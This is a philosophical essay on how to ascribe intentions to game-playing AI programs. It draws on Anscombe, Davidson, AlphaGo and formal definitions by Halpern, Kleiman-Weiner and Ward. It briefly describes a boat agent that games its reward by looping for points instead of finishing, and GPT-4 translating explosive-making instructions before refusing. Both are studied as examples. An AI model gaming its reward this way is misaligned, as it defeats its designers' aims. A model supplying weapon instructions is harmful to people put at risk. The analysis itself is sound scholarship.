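Someone can grant that a chess program has intentions and still not know what it intends by a particular move. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats the same problem in people, using the example of a man who pumps water into the tank of a house where the leaders of a murderous government live. He knows that someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the leaders. Anscombe holds that these are four descriptions of one action.

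Many other descriptions fit the man's action too. In the passage, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints for students, the pump clicks out a rhythm, his arm casts a shadow that looks like a face, and certain muscles contract. Anscombe sorts the descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The man can say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to refill the tank, and so on up to the poisoning. But if we ask why he is clicking out that rhythm, he will say he hadn't noticed. His action is intentional when described as pumping or poisoning, but unintentional when described as making a rhythm.

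The answers also put the descriptions in order, with each description giving the intention with which the man does what the previous one describes. The order ends where he no longer understands how one thing leads to the next. He hopes that better people will take power and that everyone will then live well. On Millgram's reading (*The Intention of Intention*, 2026), bringing down the government is still part of his action, but bringing about the good life is not, because he has no working idea of how that would follow.

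Donald Davidson describes a householder who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. As Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain in *Action*, Davidson, like Anscombe, counts this as one event with several descriptions, and as intentional only under the first two. For Davidson, it is intentional because the householder wanted the light on and believed that the switch would turn it on, and this desire and belief caused the finger to move. Anscombe denies that an intention is an extra item accompanying the movement. She presents her order as a relation between descriptions, not as a record of what goes on in the agent's mind.

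### Seven descriptions of a rook move

Imagine a chess position in which White has rooks on g1 and h1 and a pawn on h4. Black has a king on h8, a rook on d5 and no pawn on the h-file. The program, playing White, moves its rook from g1 to g5, where Black's rook can take it. If Black does so, the pawn on h4 retakes on g5. That clears the h-file, and White's other rook gives check along it. Suppose that Black has nothing better than to take, and that White's attack then wins. From the narrowest to the broadest, the program's behaviour has at least these descriptions:

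1. It outputs the number that stands for this move.
2. It moves the rook to g5.
3. It offers an exchange of rooks.
4. It opens the h-file.
5. It attacks the king.
6. It wins the game.
7. It maximises its expected score.

Once the program's output reaches the board, the program has moved the rook and offered the exchange. The h-file is still closed and will open only if Black takes. Michael Thompson notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a chain of answers to "Why?" often extends to future events, as it does here. Answers about the future no longer redescribe what is happening now and give only the intention with which the agent acts.

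Anscombe argues that nobody does one thing in order that another should happen while accepting that it won't happen. In Millgram's summary of her example, a man cannot be going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement. We can apply the same condition to programs that search. If Black declines the exchange in the program's principal variation, the line of play it predicts, then the program is not moving the rook simply to open the file, even if commentators often say it is. At most, it is preparing to open the file if Black takes.

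"Maximises its expected score" is awkward as the highest-level description of a program's move, because it describes how the program chooses the move, whereas "wins the game" describes a result the move helps bring about. In a hopeless position, the program still maximises its expected score with every move, and then it loses.

A chess program's inability to answer the question "Why?" does not by itself show that it lacks intentions. Anscombe ascribes intentions to animals, such as a cat stalking a bird, although the cat cannot express them. People's answers can also be wrong. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects to her account on the grounds that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why they do so. For a program that cannot speak, the order of the descriptions has to come from other evidence, such as the alternatives it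 had and the moves it would have made in other positions.

### Top, bottom or middle

One answer is that the intended description is the most general one, winning the game. If Black declines the exchange, the program abandons the h-file and looks for another way to win. If Black then leaves a bishop unprotected, the program takes it. The files and pieces that matter change from move to move, and only the goal of winning stays fixed. An observer who thought the program simply wanted the h-file open could not explain the rest of the game.

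However, several goals stay fixed in this way. In the earlier knight sacrifice example, a program whose designers counted a loss as −2 chose the quiet rook move, although the sacrifice gave it twice the chance of winning. An observer who assumed that the program wanted to win would have predicted the sacrifice. Maximising expected score describes the program's goal better, because expected score includes the values assigned to draws and losses.

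The opposite answer is that the program selects single moves and that observers add any higher-level description. List's account of intentional explanation lends this some plausibility. On that account, an agent has several options, evaluates them with a view to its goals, and chooses one on that basis. A chess program's options are the legal moves, and "attack the king" is never one of them. A reactive policy outputs only a probability for each move. Davidson can sound as if he agrees, since he wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

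However, Davidson held that people intend more than their bodily movements. The movement of the householder's finger is the same event as turning on the light, and it is intentional under both descriptions. Similarly, a traveller at a ticket machine chooses between buttons, but she presses one in order to get to Leeds. An agent that chooses among moves may still have reasons for its choice that are about more than the moves.

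Those who favour an intermediate level of description argue that "to win" applies to every move the program makes, good or bad, and so cannot explain why it made a particular move. For example, they argue that explaining why the rook went to g5 instead of f1 requires mentioning the h-file.

The argument for the middle level of description, on which the program intends to open the file, is strong for programs that search but unproven for those that only react. Suppose a program gives the move to g5 a 70% chance of winning and the move to f1 a 55% chance. A defender of the top level can explain the choice by the aim of winning and these two estimates, without mentioning the file. But this doesn't explain why the estimates differ. In a program that searches, they differ because of the lines it has examined, where the rook on h1 gives check once the file is open. In a reactive network, the 70%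 may sum up hundreds of small features of the position, none of which amounts to a plan.

### What would have changed the move

Philosophers who disagree about whether intentions are causes can still use similar tests to identify why someone acted. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum report one that philosophers who reject Davidson's causal account can use to tell the reason a person acted on from one she merely had. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it were not delicious, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it because it was healthy.

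List uses a test of the same kind to identify causes. He calls a mental state a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would also have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. By this test, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm, because he would not have raised it without the intention and would have raised it with the same intention on a similar occasion.

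The test grew out of a dispute about whether higher-level properties can cause anything. Many philosophers have argued that they cannot, because the physical properties they depend on already do all the causing. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, reply that a lower-level property prevents a higher-level one from being a cause in some cases but not in others.

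If one number in the exact state of a chess program's network had differed by a millionth when it chose the rook move, the program would almost certainly have made the same move, so the exact state fails List's first condition. The broader state of rating the line with the open file above the alternatives probably meets that condition, because without it the program would probably have played something else. In the case of Deep Blue's accidental move in 1997, however, the bug made the difference rather than the aim of winning.

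The lowest-level description of the move, outputting a particular number, is not the intended one. Engineers could renumber all the moves and change the connection to the board to match. The program would then output a different number, but the rook would still go to g5. The program has to output a number to make the move, just as a human player has to contract certain muscles, but the number plays no part in the reason for the move.

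We can test the intermediate descriptions by altering the position so that the move still has one result, but that result no longer leads to the next. The table shows what we should expect from a strong program that plays to win, assuming a better move is available in each altered position.

| Result that remains | Result that disappears | How to arrange it | Does the program still play the rook to g5? |
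|---|---|---|---|
| Rook on g5 | Exchange of rooks | Put Black's rook on d7, where it cannot take | No |
| Exchange of rooks | Open h-file | Put White's pawn on h3 and let a bishop guard g5 | No |
| Open h-file | Attack on the king | Put Black's king on a8 | No |
| Attack on the king | Win | Give Black's king a safe way out | No |

If removing one result of a move would stop the program from playing it, the program wanted the remaining result only as a means to the one removed. But a program with a fixed preference for open files would still play the rook to g5 with Black's king far away on a8, so its final aim in playing the move is to put the rook on the open file.

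Before concluding that a chess program wants an open file for its own sake, we would have to rule out that it overrates open files as a way of winning. Many older programs had an explicit bonus for a rook on an open file, and it isn't obvious whether to call such a bonus a belief about what wins or a liking for files. We could test this by offering the program a choice between an open file and an immediate checkmate that it can see. If it takes the mate, it was treating the file as a sign of a coming win, whereas keeping the file would mean it wants the file itself.

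In all four altered positions the program still aims to win but does not play the rook to g5. The aim of winning therefore fails List's second condition as an explanation of this particular move, unless "similar circumstances" covers only positions in which the same attack works. It does pass both conditions as an explanation of why the program plays winning moves when it can find them.

The middle-level description, which refers to the h-file, explains why the rook went to g5 instead of f1. The goal of winning, at the top level, explains why the program meets every new defence with a new attempt. These descriptions answer different questions and are compatible, so no single one is the intended description for a program like this. A description can still be wrong, such as one that explains the move by its output number.

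### Half a point or twenty

In Go, maximising territory sounds almost the same as winning, but assuming that a good player has that goal can lead to the wrong prediction of their move. Players win by finishing with more points than their opponents, and most points come from surrounded territory. White's compensation for moving second usually includes half a point, which rules out draws and makes half a point the smallest possible margin of victory.

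Suppose a Go program is choosing between a safe move and an ambitious one, with the following invented estimates. If the program loses, it loses by ten points whichever move it chose.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin of a win | Expected reward (+1 or −1) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 0.5 points | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.495 − 0.1 ≈ 0.4 points |
| Ambitious | 90% | 20 points | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 18 − 1 = 17 points |

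An observer who thinks the program wants territory would not notice the error in most positions, because more territory usually means a better chance of winning. The two goals conflict only where extra points make a win less certain. In those positions, the observer will predict the ambitious move, but the program will play the safe one.

A small change to the reward would make the observer right. If the designers added b for each point of a winning margin and subtracted b for each point of a losing one, the safe move would be worth about 0.98 + 0.4b and the ambitious move 0.80 + 17b. The ambitious move would then be better if b were greater than about 0.011, which is just over a hundredth of the value of a win.

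Silver and colleagues rewarded AlphaGo equally for every win, with no bonus for a larger margin. According to Stegmaier (2019), in *Have You Watched “AlphaGo”?*, an account of the documentary about AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its developers explained its odd-looking moves in that match by saying that it doesn't care about the margin. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes the journal Nature as saying that the algorithm "seems to be holding back its power" and sometimes loses material for a better chance of winning, whereas human players tend to maximise territory.

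AlphaGo's play when it was losing supports the same reading. A player who cared about the margin would try to keep a loss small. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo began to make threats that he could easily refute and that gave up points or later opportunities. Anders Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, links these moves to AlphaGo optimising its chance of winning rather than its margin. When every sound move loses, a threat the opponent might overlook can look like the best remaining chance, and the lost points don't matter.

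It would still be wrong to say that the program intends to win by half a point, because it would have been just as likely to play the safe move if that move had won by twenty points with the same 99% chance. Giving up points does not always make a win safer, either. In games that AlphaGo played against itself, the winning side sometimes let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point near the end, when it was certain to win anyway. When every available move wins, the reward gives the program no reason to prefer one of them, so it probably did not give up those points to protect its lead, as a commentator might say.

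No position could show whether AlphaGo is trying to win or to maximise its expected score, the top two descriptions on the ladder, because the same move is always best for both. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no draws, a move with probability p of winning has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is highest exactly when p is highest. Only a change in the rules or the reward could show which description fits the program better.

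### Means and side effects

The half-point margin is a side effect, an outcome that an agent causes, perhaps foreseeably, but does not act to bring about. In one version of Anscombe's pumping story, the man knows that the water is poisoned, but he has no part in the plot and says that he was only doing his job. If that is true, he refills the tank to earn his wage, and he foresees and accepts the poisoning. Anscombe holds that, given this answer, the poisoning is not an intentional action. Others would say that he poisons the family intentionally but without intending to, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts forward in its entry on intention. Both sides agree that the poisoning is not his aim.

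The difference matters morally. In her pamphlet against an honorary degree for President Truman, Anscombe argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder, and that the bombing of Hiroshima was such a choice. Careful attacks on munitions factories are also certain to kill some innocent people, but the extracts in God and the Good Life show that she did not consider those deaths necessarily murder.

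Anscombe denied that people can choose their intentions by saying the right words to themselves. Otherwise, as Millgram notes, the man at the pump could answer a murder charge by saying that he had meant only to get paid. What he would have done in other circumstances is better evidence of his intention. If the poison had failed to reach the house, a conspirator would have tried to fix the problem, whereas a man who only wanted his wage would have gone on pumping.

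As a general rule, someone who intends an end and has settled on a way of reaching it also intends the steps involved, but not everything else those steps cause. In the chess example, Black's capture on g5 is a means, because White's pawn cannot leave the h-file without it. Suppose the attack also leaves a white pawn on a2 undefended, and Black will take it. The loss of that pawn is a side effect, because the attack would work just as well if the pawn were protected and nothing else changed.

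A program's estimate of its winning chances is a single number that combines all of a move's expected effects, such as an open file, a check or a lost pawn, so it does not distinguish means from side effects. To tell them apart, we need to know which events the win depends on in the line the program expects. A program that searches has examined that line move by move, so an investigator can remove an event from it and see whether the program would still win. A reactive policy, which does not search, may provide only the estimate or the move.

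The difference-making test can also count too much as a purpose. The moral philosopher Frances Kamm describes someone who gives a party to have fun with her friends. She would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help. Kamm argues that she gives the party *because* her friends will feel indebted, not *in order to* make them feel indebted. The rook move could have the same structure. The capture on g5 takes Black's rook off the d-file, and White's attack might be too risky if that rook stayed there to threaten White's king. The rook's departure would then make a difference to White's choice, but on Kamm's view it could still be a condition of the attack rather than one of its aims.

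An agent can also achieve its goal in a way it did not plan. In one of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. It sounds wrong to say that the man killed his victim intentionally, although he meant to kill him and did. Suppose, similarly, that Black escapes the attack on the h-file but loses on time because finding the defence took too long. The program aimed to win and did, but its attack on the king did not produce the win in the way it had calculated. An intention to win by a certain means includes at least a rough idea of how the means will work. This is another reason not to infer intentions from the final result.

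### Levels built into the agent

An action can have more descriptions of Anscombe's kind without any change in the agent. In *The phenomenology of action* (2008), Elisabeth Pacherie proposes a different kind of level, in which separate states control human action at the same time. A distal intention sets the goal and general plan, sometimes long in advance. A proximal intention fits the plan to the present situation and starts the action. A motor intention controls the details of the movement over fractions of a second, mostly outside awareness.

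A human chess player may decide before the game to attack on the kingside, decide at move 20 to play the rook to g5, and then adjust her grip as she lifts it. AlphaGo made only the second kind of decision, which move to play. Aja Huang, one of its programmers, placed its stones on the board against Lee Sedol, so any motor intentions in its moves were his. AlphaGo also had no separate component that chose a plan for the next twenty moves. It evaluated long lines of play but selected one move at a time. A move can therefore have several true descriptions even though only one process selected it.

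Designers can build further levels into an agent. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a standard way to do this, called an option, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each situation. In a building with several rooms, for example, an option might take the agent from anywhere in a room to a particular doorway. The agent can then choose between doorways instead of single steps.

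It learns the value of an option in much the same way as the Atari player learned the value of an action. If the option runs for k steps, the agent moves its estimate towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏQ(s′, o′)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards received on the way, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, o′) is the estimated value of the best option available in the situation where the first one stops.

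Options weaken the argument that an agent selects only single moves. If a chess program had an option for opening the h-file, "open the h-file" would be among its choices, and choosing it would control several moves in a row. The option would also do well on List's test, because switching to another option would change the moves, and the same option would produce similar moves in similar positions. The mid-level description would then correspond to a working part of the agent. The designers' label for the option would not establish what it does, however, since an option called "open the h-file" might have learned to push the h-pawn whether or not the file opened.

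An active option also resembles the commitments that Bratman thinks essential to intention, because the agent does not reconsider it at every step. But Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that an agent can do better by interrupting an option whenever it estimates that another would be better. If the agent makes that comparison before every move, it is again choosing each move afresh.

Agents that learn their own options tend to make them shorter and shorter. An agent can earn the best possible score by choosing single actions, so the score itself gives it no reason to keep its options long. In *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (2018), Jean Harb, Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues gave the agent a reason to stay with an option by penalising it for switching to another. The penalty represents the effort of deciding, so the explanation resembles Bratman's, which traces human plans to people's limited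 time for deliberation.

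## Formal definitions of intention applied to game players

Removing a chess move's results one at a time shows which ones the program's choice depended on, but someone has to decide which results to remove and which other moves to compare. Formal definitions of intention make these decisions explicit. Two people who apply the same definition to the same model of a game will reach the same conclusion, although they may still disagree about the model.

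The definitions lead to different conclusions about an invented boat race, a simplified version of the game in which a program circled for bonus points. If the boat loops round a lagoon, it hits 20 targets worth 1 point each, crashes repeatedly and never finishes. If it heads for the finish, it earns 10 points, hits no targets and avoids the crashes. Crashes don't reduce the score, so the boat loops and scores 20 instead of 10. Most people would say that it loops in order to hit the targets and that the crashes are a side effect.

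### Requirements drawn from law

Courts already have to decide whose intentions matter when a program acts. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a Singapore case about a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine, that lost its market data and carried out trades at about 250 times the going rate. A programmer at the trading firm B2C2 had set that price nine months earlier for the firm's algorithm to use when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court reasoned that the algorithms always gave the same output for the same input, so it examined what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, and it rejected Quoine's argument. By this reasoning, if a chess network always plays its top-rated move, a court would examine what its designers knew and intended, even if they cannot explain the move.

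Ashton aims for a definition of intention that applies to the algorithm itself, which requires ten things. Six concern the world and the agent's effect on it: a measurable state, actions the agent can choose, a notion of likelihood, a notion of causation, workable causal models, and results that follow from actions. The agent also needs its own causal model, plans, and aims, and whoever judges it needs an accurate causal model for comparison.

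The rules of a board game supply most of this list. The main doubt about a reactive network is whether it has a causal model of its own. Ashton accepts that an agent trained by reward plans implicitly, even if it never looks far ahead, because its training passes information about later rewards back to earlier situations. But a learner still trying out moves at random hardly intends their results, since it makes the moves to find out what the results are.

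The definition itself has to meet twelve further requirements, which the table gives with invented chess examples.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Awareness | A program can intend only results that it can detect or infer |
| Free choice | It intends nothing by a move if it has no other legal move |
| Performance | It has to play the sacrifice, not just rate it highly |
| Causal link | It cannot intend a win that its moves do nothing to bring about |
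| Knowledge of effects | It does not intend a lucky mate that it failed to foresee |
| Low odds are no excuse | It can intend a trap that rarely works |
| Means follow ends | If it intends a mate that requires an open file, it intends to open the file |
| Side effects | It "obliquely" intends the near-certain loss of a pawn elsewhere |
| Commitment | It intends a later move only if it has committed itself to making it |
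| Subjective judgement | What matters is its own estimate of the position |
| Timing | It must have the intention when it moves |
| Success is unnecessary | It can intend to win by an attack that fails |

Ashton's definition of direct intent, the strongest kind, has four conditions. The agent must have had an alternative, be able to observe or infer the result, foresee that its action can cause the result, and aim at the result. The aim can be explicit, but the last condition is also met if the agent estimated that some alternative was less likely to produce the result. Ashton defends this "implicit aim" clause as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe anyone's thoughts. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny intending harm.

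The clause is too broad when applied to the boat. It implies that the boat directly intends the crashes, because the boat can foresee them and could have avoided them by heading for the finish. Taken literally, the definition gives the crashes the same status as the targets, even though one of Ashton's own requirements puts side effects in a separate category. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), also by Ashton, defines that category by adding to two existing formal accounts that separate aims from side effects.

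### What the agent would do if its action made no difference

One of those accounts is in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe a situation using variables and equations specifying how each variable depends on others. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and a utility, or numerical value, to each complete outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

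Under one formal definition, an agent intends an action if it performs the action, has at least one alternative and expects no alternative to do better. The only legal escape from check fails the second condition because the player has no alternative. Deep Blue fails the third in the case of a move it made because a bug kept it from playing the one it rated best.

They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if its action had made no difference to that outcome. One of their examples shows why this is too simple. Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death.

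Their solution is to test sets of variables. They fix the variables in a set at the values the agent's action would produce, and ask whether some alternative action then becomes at least as good. The agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set that passes this test but would fail if any member were removed. In Louis's case, the set containing both deaths passes and neither death passes alone, so he intends to affect both.

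The answer also depends on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives the modeller allows. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that earns $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that paid the same and pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Explaining why a rook went to g5 instead of f1 involves the same kind of contrast.

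Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define what it means for an agent to intend to bring about a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the value must be possible, and no other possible value can have higher expected utility. They admit that "hopes" is often the better word when the best outcome is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket. The word also suits the threats AlphaGo made in the game it lost to Lee, which could save the game only if he overlooked them.

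*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) finds two faults in this last step. It can imply that an agent intends outcomes it cannot influence, and that an agent does not intend the outcome that was plainly its reason for acting. The paper's example is an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but not one it can cause. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the watching that its recommendations produce.

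The same result could arise in a tournament that gives a chess program 2 points if its opponent does not turn up and 1 point for winning at the board. Under the definition, the program intends its opponent's absence, which is its best possible outcome, and does not intend to win at the board.

### Guaranteeing the outcome under another policy

Ward and colleagues repair this by asking about particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another policy would make the other policy at least as good. White opens the h-file intentionally, for example, if some other move would be just as good once the file was certain to open anyway. Formally, the condition is

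E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W)

π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. U is the agent's total utility, and E stands for its expected value. Y is a set of outcomes, and W says in which settings they are fixed, where a setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y for free. If the right side is at least as large, the outcomes in Y account for the agent's preference for π.

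Nothing in the boat race is random, so the calculation covers only one setting. Looping yields 20 points. For each outcome of looping, the table shows what heading for the finish would yield if that outcome were guaranteed.

| Outcome guaranteed | Points for heading to the finish | At least 20? | Does the boat intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets hit | 20 + 10 = 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Crashes | 10 | No | No |
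| Race left unfinished | 0 | No | No |
| Final score of 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes, and no smaller set of settings, satisfies the inequality. Without this condition, the targets and the crashes would count as intended together, because guaranteeing both also yields 30 points. The condition excludes the pair because the targets satisfy the inequality without the crashes.

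The minimality condition also excludes the setting in which the chess program's opponent is absent. The program then gets its 2 points whatever its policy, so guaranteeing them changes nothing. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome.

A diagram of the model, with arrows from causes to effects, can also rule out some intentions without any calculation. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the agent's decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. The crashes lie on no such path, because the score does not depend on them. The same paths show where an agent could have an instrumental goal, an outcome it pursues as a means to another.

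The definition also agrees with Kamm that the host of the party intends the fun but not her friends' sense of debt. Suppose that the fun is worth 10 to her and that cleaning up takes away 12 if she does it alone but only 4 if she has help. The party is then worth 6 if her friends feel indebted and help, and staying at home is worth 0. If she could have the fun without the party, staying at home would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so she intends the fun. If her friends were going to feel indebted anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0, so she does not intend their sense of debt. A test that only removes results cannot distinguish the two, because she would not give the party if either were missing.

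### The modeller's variables

The boat intends both to hit the targets and to reach a score of 20. The definition thus allows descriptions at several levels, much as Anscombe accepts several for the man at the pump. But it allows a description only if the model contains a variable for it. If the model contains only the choice of route and the final score, the score is the only outcome the boat could intend.

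Dividing a variable into parts can also change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose the model has a separate variable for each of the 20 targets. Guaranteeing any ten targets raises the score for finishing to 20, which is enough, but guaranteeing nine raises it only to 19, so every minimal set contains exactly ten targets. The boat intends each target, and any ten together, but not all 20 together.

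This odd result disappears if the only alternative is to stay at the start for 0 points, because then all 20 targets are needed to match looping. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had a similar problem with a philanthropist who supports both schools and clinics, and they also solved it by comparing his choice with doing nothing. In both cases, changing the alternative changes the result, even though the boat and the philanthropist stay the same.

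Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on how the situation is modelled. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, that person intends his death. They think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death. So the right variables are those the agent distinguishes, which for a trained network depends on what the network represents.

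The definition can also fail to count a higher-level goal as intended even when the model includes that goal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who values good grades and a job equally and will get the job if she gets the grades. An equivalent chess program would score 10 points for capturing the queen and 10 for winning, in a position where the capture makes the win certain. Guaranteeing the capture also guarantees the win, so the capture is enough on its own. Guaranteeing only the win leaves the program without the points for the queen. The program therefore intends to capture the queen but not to win. In the student's case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restore the intention to get the job by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which separates the grades from what makes them valuable.

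The number of sets to check grows quickly with the number of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally intractable, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

### Reading intentions from changes in behaviour

Applying the inequality requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, which an observer of a trained network usually does not. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. If the boat heads for the finish when someone credits it with the 20 targets in advance, it intended to hit them, but if it keeps looping when the crashes are guaranteed, it did not intend to crash.

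The two versions provably agree if the agent responds in the best possible way to every change in its environment and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The second condition matters for the boat's final score. If a score of 20 is guaranteed, looping and finishing are equally good, so a boat that keeps looping out of habit will appear not to have intended the score. The first condition is harder to meet. A network with frozen weights may not detect that the targets are already credited to it, and would then keep looping whatever its aim was. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence for an intention than unchanged behaviour is against one.

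A change of behaviour does not prove much about simple systems, since even a thermostat passes the behavioural test if it turns off its heater because a second heater is keeping the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that using it to ascribe intentions is more appropriate when a system can be better modelled as a rational agent.

Besides the CoinRun agent, they tested the language model GPT-4 in a small word game, instructing it to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted by suggesting a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not when the question mentioned an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

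In another version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first asked the user to guess a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it tried to get them to say "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore an intended means to getting them to say "banana". These are single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether a reply had changed in meaning or only in wording.

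The test can mislead, as an example from the same paper shows. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. They think the teaching may have been intentional in that case. In both explanations, the added sentence changed the agent's beliefs or goals as well as guaranteeing an outcome. Similarly,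 moving a piece in a board game to guarantee one result may reveal a threat that the program had missed.

### Different rewards, the same best play

Even perfect play in every position may not reveal which goal an agent has. Suppose that one chess agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A second agent gets the same rewards, plus the change in its material lead after each turn, which is negative if the lead shrinks. When the game ends, its remaining lead is subtracted, so a full game gives the same total under both schemes.

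If the second agent wins a knight worth 3, gives up a rook worth 5, and then gives mate, it ends the game 2 behind. The settlement returns 2 to it, so its gains and losses add up to zero.

This happens in every game. If Φ(s) is the agent's material lead in position s, the payment for going from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole game the payments are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(last position)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

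Each intermediate lead appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The lead is zero at the start, and the settlement amounts to setting Φ(end) to zero. The two agents therefore earn the same total in every possible game, so the best moves are the same for both.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that added rewards of this kind never change which policies are best. With a discount factor γ, the added reward becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Designers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, because an agent learns faster if it gets feedback before the end of the game.

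Someone who looked only at the second agent's rewards during the game might conclude that it wants material, while someone who looked at the results would say that it wants to win. If the agent plays perfectly, no position can show who is right, but changing the reward could. For instance, if the settlement were cancelled and the agents learned of the change, the second would start to hoard pieces and the first would play as before. Imperfect agents may differ even without this change, because the early rewards affect what they learn first.

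Ng and Russell described a more extreme form of the problem in 2000, when they studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every policy is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Inferring a goal therefore requires a further reason to prefer one candidate, such as that the agent's choices are much better than the alternatives for achieving it.

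Ward's inequality does not remove the ambiguity, because it takes the utility as given. If the model includes the settlement, the inequality gives the same result for both chess agents, since an agent with guaranteed material also has to give it back. If the model omits the settlement, the second agent counts as wanting material for its own sake.

### Measuring intention by degree

Real players make mistakes, so a definition that assumes the best possible choice may find that they intend nothing. Several researchers measure intention by degree instead. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) does this for Markov decision processes, which are models in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. Its "intention quotient" expresses how close an agent's policy comes to the best policy for reaching a given goal. On a scale from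 0 to 1, this is

(P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

where P(agent) is the agent's chance of reaching the goal, and the other two are the lowest and highest chances that any policy could give it. If the worst policy wins 10% of the time, the best 90% and the agent 74%, the quotient is 0.64 / 0.80, or 0.8.

The quotient means little when the agent has hardly any influence. Near the end of a Go game, the chance of winning might lie between 98% and 100% whatever the player does. A player at 98.5% would then have a quotient of only 0.25, despite being just 1.5 percentage points below the best possible chance. The method therefore also considers the scope of agency, which is the difference between the highest and lowest chances. It sets an upper threshold for evidence that the behaviour was intentional and a lower one for evidence that it was not, and gives no verdict between them. In *Towards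 Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) uses the two measures to investigate harm after the event, and generates counterfactual versions of the episode as further evidence.

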